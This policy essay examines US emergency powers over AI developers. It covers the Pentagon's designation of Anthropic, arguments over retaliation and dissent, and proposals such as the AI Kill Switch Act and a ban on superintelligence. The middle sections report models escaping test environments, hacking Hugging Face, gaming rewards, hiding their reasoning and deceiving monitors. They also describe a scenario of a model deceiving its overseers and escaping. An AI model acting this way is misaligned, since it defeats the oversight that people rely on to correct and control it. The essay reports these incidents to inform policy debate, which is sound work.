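One difficulty with this view is that every developer's models are opaque. The California court added that many ordinary software suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update without the department noticing. It also described how the department can limit this risk with Claude. Testers give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models, and the department decides when to install a new version. The department was also auditing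 its existing Anthropic technology for tampering, and the government did not claim to have found any.

A defender can reply that tests cover only the situations testers think of, so a model could pass them all and still refuse an order in a battle nobody imagined. That is true, and it means the maker's intentions matter. A record of concealed defects or broken promises would be a good reason to distrust a supplier. But the department relied partly on Anthropic's public criticism, and if criticism proves that a company is untrustworthy, no supplier can safely criticise the government.

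Anthropic's beliefs are still relevant, because a company that cares strongly about how its model is used is more likely to train those views into it. But Anthropic stated its limits openly and offered to help the department replace Claude, and a company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to do either.

Hegseth's own strategy is also hard to reconcile with the argument from opacity. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as intended. He wanted the military to use the newest models within thirty days of their public release. Having so little time for testing makes trust in the maker more important, but the department chose that deadline. A defender could reply that a military in a hurry may have to tolerate accidental errors but should not tolerate deliberate interference. That distinction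 is sound, but it means the department needed evidence that Anthropic might interfere deliberately, and opacity alone is not such evidence.

### Acting before a hearing

Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and defenders argue that a government at war cannot hold a hearing before it removes a dangerous supplier. In April, the appeals court found this argument persuasive enough to leave the designation in force while it considered the case. According to the Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a conflict.

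Some emergencies require the government to act without warning. If officials told a terrorist group that they were about to freeze its bank accounts, it would move the money. Anthropic had nothing comparable to move. The department planned to keep using Claude for months and controlled when any new model was deployed, so it probably had time to write to the company and consider its reply.

The government answered that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards and go to court. But an earlier exchange could have improved the decision, because Anthropic could have corrected the risk memorandum's mistake about its control over delivered models before Hegseth signed anything.

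Hwang and Roland (2026), in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, accept that the department's power over its supply chain deserves "serious respect", but point out that Congress also set procedures and conditions for using it. Members of Congress are elected too, so anyone who defends the power on democratic grounds has a reason to insist that the department follow them.

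### Criticism without a right to be a supplier

Thayer says a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but may not become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His colleague at AFPI, O'Neill (2026), goes further. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, she says that a company that sells into the defence market and presents itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology. Taken literally, this would mean that a company gives up its right to refuse once the military relies on it, whereas Thayer would let a supplier leave. O'Neill's position might make developers hesitate to sell to the military at all.

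Nobody has a right to a government contract, and the California court agreed that the department could choose its own AI supplier. But it held that Anthropic had a legal interest in being considered for federal work on the same terms as everyone else. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the Washington appeal, warned more broadly that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to a passage quoted by MeriTalk.

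Michael compared the dispute to one in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, after its employees protested. The department did not label Google a security risk, and the company later resumed working with the military. This suggests that patience can win back a reluctant company, but waiting was harder in 2026 because the department had no other model ready for classified work.

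Some critics of Anthropic call it naive, arguing that a state will inevitably crush any company that tries to set conditions on technology this powerful. Wiblin, a podcast host, rightly treats this charge separately from the charge that Anthropic was undemocratic, because predicting that the government will win does not show that it should.

### The limits that defenders accept

None of these defenders asks for unlimited use of AI. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Michael said "We want guardrails", provided they suit military work. Critics ask why the department would not sign a contract forbidding things it did not want to do. The department answers that the law should set the limits, whether or not it plans to test them. The department's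 assurance about its intentions is less useful to the public than a contract or a statute, because the next secretary can ignore it.

Defenders also accept some role for the courts. Thayer agreed with the California judge that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". In March, the government told the appeals court that the designation was limited in scope, according to *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature* (Lyskawa, 2026). In the California case, the government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's secondary boycott.

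The government has been less clear about political punishment. It denied retaliating against Anthropic and said Hegseth had acted within his discretion, as Setty (2026) reports in *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*. But when the California judge asked the government's lawyer whether officials would violate the First Amendment by ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president, he was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. He could have said yes without weakening the case for civilian control of the military, which doesn't depend on a power to silence the president's critics.

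## The view that these powers threaten dissent and should be narrowed

Civil liberties lawyers answer the question that the government's lawyer avoided. In a brief to the California court, FIRE and its allies, including the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that even ending a contract is unlawful when officials do it because of the supplier's speech. They think the powers used in 2026 make it too easy to punish critics, and they want Congress or the courts to narrow them.

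Some conservatives agree. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticised officials for making flimsy security claims against a business and attacking it on social media. Dean Ball, who was working in the Trump administration when it signed its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, condemned the designation in *Clawed*, a March essay in Hyperdimensional.

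### Terms that fit any AI developer

Words like "national defense" and "risk" can describe almost any company an official chooses. The 2018 supply chain statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court held that Anthropic did this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If all of them meet it, the definition doesn't distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and an official can apply it to any developer he chooses.

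Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That is close to the truth for companies that sell AI to the army, though an exaggeration for suppliers of ordinary goods such as boots. The government, however, told the full court in November that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

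Defenders can point out that meeting the definition is not enough, since the agency head must also find the exclusion necessary. Critics reply that the further steps did not restrain anyone in this case. According to the petition, the judges excused the department's procedural failures because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If so, the procedure protects a company least when the official has already made up his mind.

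On 20 October 2026, seventeen former senior security officials urged the full appeals court to rehear the case. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. According to MeriTalk, they argued that in a genuine assessment an agency identifies a specific threat, works out the possible consequences, considers alternatives and records its reasons before it acts. Hegseth announced the designation four days before he signed the formal determination. The officials called "conclusion first and justification later" the hallmark of pretext.

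The order of events does not prove pretext, because an official in a hurry can make a sound decision and do the paperwork afterwards. Other evidence makes the sequence more suspicious. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, several days after the announcement. When the government dropped its claim about delivered models, Anthropic called the result a designation "in search of a justification", according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

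The critics distrust the word "lawful" for the same reason. The ACLU and CDT recall that after the September 11 attacks, government lawyers secretly approved warrantless wiretapping by the National Security Agency and torture by the CIA. The public saw the legal reasoning only years later, and independent lawyers widely rejected it. The groups also acknowledge press reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its AI on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include many Americans' messages. The company's limit on mass surveillance may therefore have protected people less than its supporters assumed.

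### Warnings as evidence against the company

AI developers are often the first to learn where their models fail, so the public depends partly on what they choose to say. The ACLU and CDT describe AI surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's warnings, as a matter of "immense public concern". They and other critics fear that companies will stop giving such warnings if officials can use them as grounds for punishment. A cautious company lawyer who read Michael's memorandum, or saw opponents cite Anthropic's warnings against the company in court, would tell executives to say less.

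The government should consider what a supplier says about its own product, and a sensible buyer would have taken into account Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The critics can accept this, because their complaint is about a different kind of statement. In a passage that FIRE quotes, Michael also wrote that Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department, which is not evidence of how Claude behaves. General warnings about frontier models apply to every developer, so they are a poor reason to exclude just one.

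It is hard to tell how much the government's actions have discouraged people from speaking, because nobody can count the warnings that companies decide not to publish. The California court found that the actions had chilled speech, but Anthropic has kept speaking publicly. By June, its chief executive had called for a pause in AI development, according to Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). But a wealthy company that is already in court is a poor test. The legal standard is whether the punishment would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and a start-up with one government customer has much more reason to be afraid.

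Noble and McSherry defend Anthropic's right to speak, but they don't believe everything it says. They also accuse the company of adding to public anxiety by saying that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

### What the next administration could do

The former officials warned that the ruling gives "this and future administrations authorization to punish any company that falls out of favor". According to MeriTalk, the officials served under presidents of both parties. Republicans may discount the warning because the best known of them worked for Democrats, but Republicans have at least as much reason to worry about this power, since their opponents will eventually hold it.

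Ball mentions that suppliers of telecommunications technology, such as Elon Musk's satellite service Starlink, commonly restrict the countries where the military can use it. If a future Democratic president demanded Starlink for all lawful uses and Musk refused, officials could argue that his company's control over the service was itself a supply chain risk, and could cite an appeals court ruling in support.

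A precedent makes these powers easier to abuse, even though an unscrupulous president would not need one, since both supply chain statutes were in force long before 2026. No earlier administration had used a supply chain designation on an American company, as Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*. The next official to try it can copy what worked instead of guessing how judges will respond, as the first had to.

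Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute adds that foreign governments might copy the tactic and threaten to blacklist American technology companies that refuse their demands. This is more speculative, because governments already have ways to pressure foreign companies.

### Safeguards that depend on permission

Companies might also respond to the threat of punishment by changing their products. The former officials wrote that no company can keep a commitment to safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that OpenAI negotiated limits of its own when it signed the department's terms, but can enforce them only by walking away if the government breaks them. Anthropic had assumed it could walk away too. If leaving brings a designation, the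 article argues, the limits in every other developer's contract become less credible.

There is no public evidence that a developer has dropped a safeguard out of fear or slanted its model to please the government. In June, pressure instead led Anthropic to add a safeguard to get its models back on sale. The 2026 record better supports the more general worry that frightened companies will do whatever officials currently want, which will sometimes make their models safer.

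It could also make them slower to release models. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two free-market critics of AI regulation, who warned after the June export controls that companies would "slow-walk new models". Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

### When a harsh act is retaliation

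As FIRE explains, a company that claims retaliation must prove that the agency would not have acted if the company had stayed silent. An agency can therefore still punish an outspoken company for fraud, or stop buying a product that does not work. Critics of these powers do not need to show that every harsh act against an outspoken company is retaliation.

In March, Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, wrote that everyone agreed the department could stop using Claude. The question was whether it broke the law "when it went further", according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). FIRE and its allies would treat even the loss of the contract as suspect, because the government may not deny a benefit to punish speech, even if nobody has a right to that benefit.

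Their principle is sound but would be hard to apply to ordinary purchasing. A supplier that expected to lose its contract could criticise the department first and then sue. The requirement to prove the cause deals with much of this problem, since the department could show that it would have ended the contract anyway over the disputed clause. The line Lin draws is easier for officials to follow, and it still covers the boycott and the government-wide ban.

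The June export controls are a harder case. Noble and McSherry thought the government had singled Anthropic out, because other models with similar abilities faced only voluntary testing. They wrote this on 18 June, and the comparison weakened eight days later when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. They did not claim to know the government's motive, and allowed that the controls might be "simply a misguided security measure". They objected regardless of the motive, because they consider export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" and especially suspect when officials impose them without clear standards.

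### Speech or terms of business

FIRE and its allies oppose forced retraining on free speech grounds, and extend the argument to the usage policy, which they say reinforces the values that Anthropic trains into Claude. The argument is stronger for training than for the usage policy, because training affects what Claude says, whereas a ban on mass surveillance limits what a customer does with the answers. That ban looks much like a car rental company's ban on racing, which people don't regard as expressing an opinion. The California court did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are protected speech, as EFF acknowledged when it welcomed the ruling.

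A broad victory on this point could also hurt people who want safer AI. If a developer's design choices are protected speech, a reckless company could challenge a law requiring its model to refuse to help with biological weapons. The government would have a much better justification for that law, but it would still have to defend it in court.

The critics can mostly avoid the question of whether contract terms are speech, because Anthropic's public statements are speech either way. Its claim, as Calvert (2026) describes it in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, rests on the allegation that it was punished for safety views it had expressed publicly.

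Ball also argues from private property. He imagines the military demanding everyone's Google search data and threatening to designate Google if it objected to the terms. Google would be paid but could neither set conditions nor refuse. Congress has let the government compel some sales since 1950 under the Defense Production Act, which complicates this argument. But that law authorizes compulsion openly, while a designation compels a sale by punishing a seller who refuses.

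### Whether the state would be helpless

Ball accepts a good deal of the government's case. He distinguishes between a technical limit, such as a warranty that covers a fighter jet only below a certain altitude, and a policy limit that forbids the air force to fly higher. He thinks Anthropic's terms felt more like policy, and that the military probably should not agree to such terms. But two administrations did agree to them, and he lists milder ways to get out:

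- The department could have cancelled the contract and said publicly that it would not accept policy limits.
- It could have advised its contractors not to accept such limits from their own suppliers.
- It could have added a clause to its purchasing rules for classified AI that banned these limits and gave suppliers a deadline to waive them.

The last two would have dealt with the government's worry about Claude inside other companies' products. The six-month phase-out left time to rewrite purchasing rules. The Cato Institute adds that if the department had only cancelled the contract and found another vendor, it could have returned to Anthropic when it needed to. The former officials also worried about losing access, and pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos.

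These tools would protect the military from an unreliable supplier but would do nothing about a developer that sold the public a model capable of serious cyber attacks and refused to fix it, because the danger would not come through a government contract. Noble and McSherry accept that real cyber security risks may justify limited regulation, provided the rules are rational and evenhanded. Wiblin similarly argues that people can support AI regulation and still object to what happened to Anthropic, since it matters how a government intervenes and what it is trying to achieve.

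This answer is fair in principle, but it depends on Congress, and Ball himself calls the idea of passing a law "increasingly a joke" in America today. Narrowing the supply chain statutes before Congress passes a replacement would leave few gaps, but narrowing export controls that early could leave the government with no quick way to stop a dangerous release.

### What the critics would cut

Most people who hold this view want to stop the government from using supply chain powers on American companies that have no hostile intent. On 5 March, leaders from national security, business and civil society wrote to the armed services committees of Congress to express "serious concern" about this use. The Foundation for American Innovation published the letter as *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026). The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* goes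 furthest and suggests repealing the supply chain law altogether, even though it is useful against Chinese companies such as Huawei.

Repeal would be too drastic a response to one misuse. A test of intent would also miss some threats, because an employee could hide a harmful function in a model without the company's knowledge, or the model could behave destructively without anyone having planned it. Rozenshtein draws a better distinction in a brief summarised by Lima-Strong and Hendrix, arguing that the law mainly targets secret threats, not suppliers negotiating in good faith. A statute based on concealment would cover a hidden function whoever put it there, but not a limit that the supplier had written into its contract.

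The critics would also end government-wide bans by social media post and require an agency to complete its findings before anyone announces a penalty. An April brief by former security officials, quoted in the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026), argues that the Constitution already forbids such punishment because it bans bills of attainder, acts that punish a named party without a trial. This is one of the weaker legal arguments, since courts have generally applied that ban to legislatures, not presidents. The practical argument is stronger, because agencies began dropping Claude within hours of the president's post, before anyone had written down a reason that Anthropic could answer.

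Finally, they would bar the government from forcing developers to change their models. EFF says officials may not "coerce a private actor to rewrite its code to serve government ends". According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Anthropic’s Position Merits Support*, Ball said the department's threats amounted to the strictest AI regulation any government was considering and came from an administration that opposes AI regulation. A complete ban would be hard to combine with the limited safety rules that EFF says it might accept, because some of those rules would probably require developers to change their models. A narrower ban could stop officials from ordering one company to remove its safeguards while still letting Congress set minimum safeguards for every developer.

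## The view that crisis powers over AI are needed but must be written in advance

Some AI safety researchers and members of Congress agree with the critics that officials have too much discretion, but also think the government may one day have to stop an AI project within hours. They want Congress to pass a law for such emergencies in advance. Legal scholars who want Congress, rather than officials or companies, to set the rules for AI partly support them.

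### A danger that could move faster than Congress

The idea is older than the Anthropic dispute. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined whether the US government could detect and respond to a sudden AI threat. In one scenario, a company lets a new model do much of its AI research. The previous model had already made that research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive its overseers and hack its way out of the company's systems. The company carries on because it fears a less careful competitor, and employees who might warn the government don't know whom to call.

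Wasil and colleagues did not estimate how likely this was. They argued that governments prepare for terrorism and pandemics without knowing what form either will take, and should do the same for AI. They recommended regular drills and written plans for specific scenarios, with "triggers" fixed in advance. They also wanted the government to place inspectors inside the companies, as it does in nuclear safety.

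Two years later, parts of the scenario had happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the public also learned that month that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own, and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that similar escapes had occurred at Anthropic and Meta, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests.

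Research has not accelerated as much as in the scenario. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was being used in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is less alarmed by the Hugging Face attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he describes a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". That description is partly fair, since the models were trying to do well on a test, but they broke into another company's systems without authorisation. The incidents are good evidence that a developer can lose control of a model for days, but much weaker evidence that this would lead to a catastrophe.

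The most direct warning comes from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many of them doubt their companies' strongest models can be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can teach it to game those rewards and get around its guardrails. The second is that models increasingly conceal their reasoning, and the most advanced ones reportedly write deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that controlling the models had been difficult or even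 impossible in some tests.

OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if that hurt the company, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If Anthropic is right, a review shortly before release could come too late.

The anonymous employees may be wrong, but they see the strongest models before anyone else. Some also fear that executives will put profits before safety, which is a reason not to let the companies alone decide whether to stop.

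### The trouble with borrowed laws

No existing statute would clearly let officials order a developer to switch off a model that had escaped. Under an export control, the developer's American staff could keep running it. The supply chain statutes cover only what agencies and their contractors use. The Defense Production Act exists to obtain services, so officials would have to go beyond that purpose to use it to stop a service.

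Officials would probably stretch one of these laws anyway, as they did with export controls in June 2026. They would have good reason to choose the option with the fewest limits, probably the unpublished export control letter. Even if they used such a letter only against a real danger, they would make it easier for their successors to use one against a critic.

A borrowed law could also fail when the government most needs to act. Raul (2026), in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, calls the governance of frontier AI the epitome of a "major question", which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Raul, a lawyer who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, accuses the White House of a power grab but also doesn't want technology companies to dominate the rules. His article is about AI governance in general, but his legal point matters in an emergency too. A developer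 that disputed the danger could ask a judge to block an order based on a stretched reading of a statute, and might win while the model was still running.

Rozenshtein (2026), the law professor who analysed the Defense Production Act, also argues in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that Congress should set these rules, rather than a defence secretary and a chief executive haggling over them. If Anthropic refuses a use, he argues, the government can buy from someone else, so only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. He admits that his distrust of the current administration makes it easy to side with Anthropic. As a harder test, he imagines a more normal president in 2029 whose supplier, Elon Musk's company xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks that president should be free to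 drop xAI.

Rozenshtein writes about military purchases, but his test also explains the appeal of an emergency law written in advance. Members of Congress who don't know which party will hold the power, or which company it will be used against, have a reason to make the law fair.

This reasoning is weaker for AI than for most industries, because AI has so few leading developers that legislators can guess whom a law will affect. Congress also wrote the 2018 supply chain law in advance, but for a different danger and in very broad terms. By February 2026, according to Rozenshtein, the government had issued only one order under it, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. A month later, officials used it against Anthropic. An AI emergency law would need much narrower wording.

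### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the closest thing to a purpose-built emergency law. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes how it would work.

1. Large developers would have to keep the technical ability to restrict users, reduce a model's computing power, disable particular capabilities or shut the model down.
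2. The secretary of homeland security would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Such incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring systems, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.
3. The secretary could then issue an order proportionate to the danger, from limiting access up to a full shutdown.
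4. The developer would carry out the order as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. Homeland Security would not get direct access to the developer's servers, so the bill allows a halt but not a takeover. That seems safer, because a government that can only stop a model can't use it against its opponents. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They rate the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium under an internationally coordinated halt but high under a US national project, though these ratings are only their judgement.

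The bill appears to leave a large gap, because it might not cover a model that a company used only internally. According to Anadolu Agency, it would apply only to companies that offer the AI system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face attack, and the employees who spoke to Axios were worried about unreleased models.

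### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

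The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to twenty years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

The bill would apply without any finding of a crisis, so it is not strictly an emergency power. Its sponsors want to stop dangerous projects before they start, so that no emergency order is needed. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each promised to stop or pause if their technology outgrows their safeguards, and accuse the companies of taking no meaningful steps to keep that promise. Several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie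 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

The main difficulty is the bill's breadth. It also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, deceive humans, and help design weapons of mass destruction. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers already have.

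The sponsors might accept that, since they want a pause. But a law that every leading developer was already breaking would let officials choose whom to prosecute, much as they can now choose whom to call a supply chain risk. The criminal penalties would also cover reckless violations, so a company could not protect its staff just by showing they had meant to comply. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

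### Objections to a new power

A new power would add to the old ones unless Congress repealed or restricted them. An official who found the Kill Switch Act's conditions inconvenient could still send an export control letter. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes no repeal and lists export controls among the tools for stopping superintelligence abroad. Supporters can reply that Congress could make the new law the only lawful way to shut down a model, but without such a clause this objection seems decisive.

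Triggers for emergency powers are also hard to write. A training-cost threshold goes out of date as computing gets cheaper, and a developer can stay below a revenue threshold by keeping its model in-house. A capability test can fail if the model hides its capabilities. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed standards and possibly licences for the most capable models, but acknowledged that their definition of these models was too imprecise for regulation.

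The two bills make opposite mistakes. The list of precursor traits would let the government act early, but it covers nearly everyone. Most of the Kill Switch Act's triggers depend on something a model has done. That is easier to prove and harder to pin on an innocent company, but the government might have to wait for the harm it wanted to prevent. Fast legal powers are also little use if nobody notices the incident for two weeks, which is a good argument for the inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed, who would be useful under any trigger.

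Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in the same week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so they did not write it in calm conditions. Reason reports concerns that it is a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". But Congress rarely legislates about dangers that nobody has seen, and it will probably write a better law after a small incident than after a disaster.

The most serious objection is that these powers could be abused for political ends. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that narrow political interests could abuse the power to restrict frontier AI. *Bern notice*, an opinion article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, raises the same worry about a department that would decide which advanced systems may proceed. The president could dismiss the head of that department, or the secretary of homeland security, for refusing to act against a critic. Thierer thinks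 the Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an attack.

Supporters can reply that officials already have this kind of power, with fewer conditions. A judge reviewing a shutdown order could at least check whether a listed incident had occurred. This reply works when the incident is a model resisting a shutdown instruction, which should leave records. It is much weaker when the trigger is a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, because a judge would probably defer to the government's experts on what might happen.

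### Where the three views part

Defenders of executive control, critics who would narrow it, and supporters of a law written in advance disagree partly about values, but also about three questions that evidence could help settle.

The defenders and the critics disagree about how often governments have used such powers politically. The defenders see the Anthropic case as a dispute with a supplier, so they see little abuse to prevent, while the critics see it as part of a pattern that includes the orders against law firms. Supporters of an advance law can accept that abuse happens, but the more common it is, the more dangerous it is to create another power.

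A judge blocked the boycott of Anthropic within a month, which the defenders can cite as proof that courts catch abuse in time. The critics reply that customers can leave sooner than that, and that the other designation stayed in force. An order to shut down a model within hours would make the problem worse, since a court could usually review it only after the company had complied.

Critics have reason to doubt that rules written in advance would bind a determined president. After September 11, the government wiretapped without warrants even though the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 already required court approval. If a president will ignore the law's conditions, the law restrains only officials who would have behaved well anyway. Supporters can answer that a president needs other people to carry out a shutdown, and that a clear law makes it easier for a company's lawyers or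 a civil servant to refuse an unlawful order.

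## Have past emergency interventions in American firms been political?

Past interventions in American firms offer some evidence about whether officials abuse emergency powers. Presidents have taken over railroads, telephone networks, a mail-order company and most of the steel industry. Some, but not all, of the owners were political enemies of the president.

An official may use emergency powers to hurt a critic or help an ally, or to carry out a policy that Congress has not adopted. AI developers have most reason to fear the first use. For past interventions, as for AI developers, the signs of political use are unequal treatment and control that is broader or lasts longer than the stated reason justifies.

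| Intervention | Trigger | Legal basis | Duration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, December 1917 | War traffic the companies could not handle | A 1916 army spending law, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | 26 months | Average operating income of the three previous years |
| Telegraph and telephone systems, August 1918 | A threatened telegraph strike | A joint resolution of Congress | 12 months | Just compensation, with a right to sue for more |
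| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | A strike in Chicago after the company defied a labour board | The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, plus claimed constitutional powers | 2 weeks | Fair and just compensation promised by statute |
| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | A strike in Detroit over the same kind of defiance | The same | Almost 10 months | The same |
| Steel mills, April 1952 | A threatened national strike | Claimed constitutional powers only | 55 days | Unsettled, because no statute provided for it |
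| General Motors, March 2020 | A feared shortage of ventilators | The Defense Production Act | About 5 months | A contract worth $489 million |

### The railroads

The railroad takeover is the best case for the defenders. Gordon's *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)* reports that service almost stopped in the severe winter of 1917 to 1918 because the companies lacked the money and equipment for wartime traffic. President Wilson announced the takeover on 26 December 1917. He put his son-in-law, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, in charge, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation’s railroads*.

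Wilson's appointment of a relative, McAdoo, invites suspicion, but little else about the takeover does. Wilson took control of the whole rail system rather than singling out any company. McAdoo filled the senior posts with experienced railroad managers, according to Financial History (2024). Congress ratified the takeover in March 1918, guaranteed the owners' income and promised to return the lines within 21 months of a peace treaty. The companies got them back on 1 March 1920. Martorelli (2024) calls the experiment reasonably successful but controversial.

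The 1916 law let the president take over transport "in time of war" to move troops and equipment, or for other purposes connected with the emergency. President Truman used it to stop a rail strike in May 1948, almost three years after the Second World War ended. He could do so because the United States had not yet signed all the peace treaties, so the war was technically still on. Willcox and Landis (1948), in *Government Seizures in Labor Disputes*, considered the authority weak and the result unfair, since the workers lost the right to strike while the companies kept running the railroads and collecting the profits. Truman used a wartime power to settle a pay dispute more than thirty years after Congress had granted it, though he was not attacking a political opponent.

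### Burleson, the wires and the socialist press

The takeover of the telegraph and telephone systems is more troubling. In the summer of 1918, the telegraph company Western Union rejected a labour board's ruling and its workers threatened to strike. Congress passed a resolution letting President Wilson control both systems during the war, and he handed them to Albert Burleson, the postmaster general. According to *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937), federal control of the Bell telephone system ran from 1 August 1918 to 31 July 1919, which means it continued for more than eight months after the armistice.

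Burleson wanted more than uninterrupted service, and in *AS Burleson to Woodrow Wilson* he sent the president a draft statement with arguments for public ownership of the wires. The government also made a privacy argument. The Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a statement prepared for Wilson, cites an October 1918 law against tapping the lines or disclosing messages while the government ran them.

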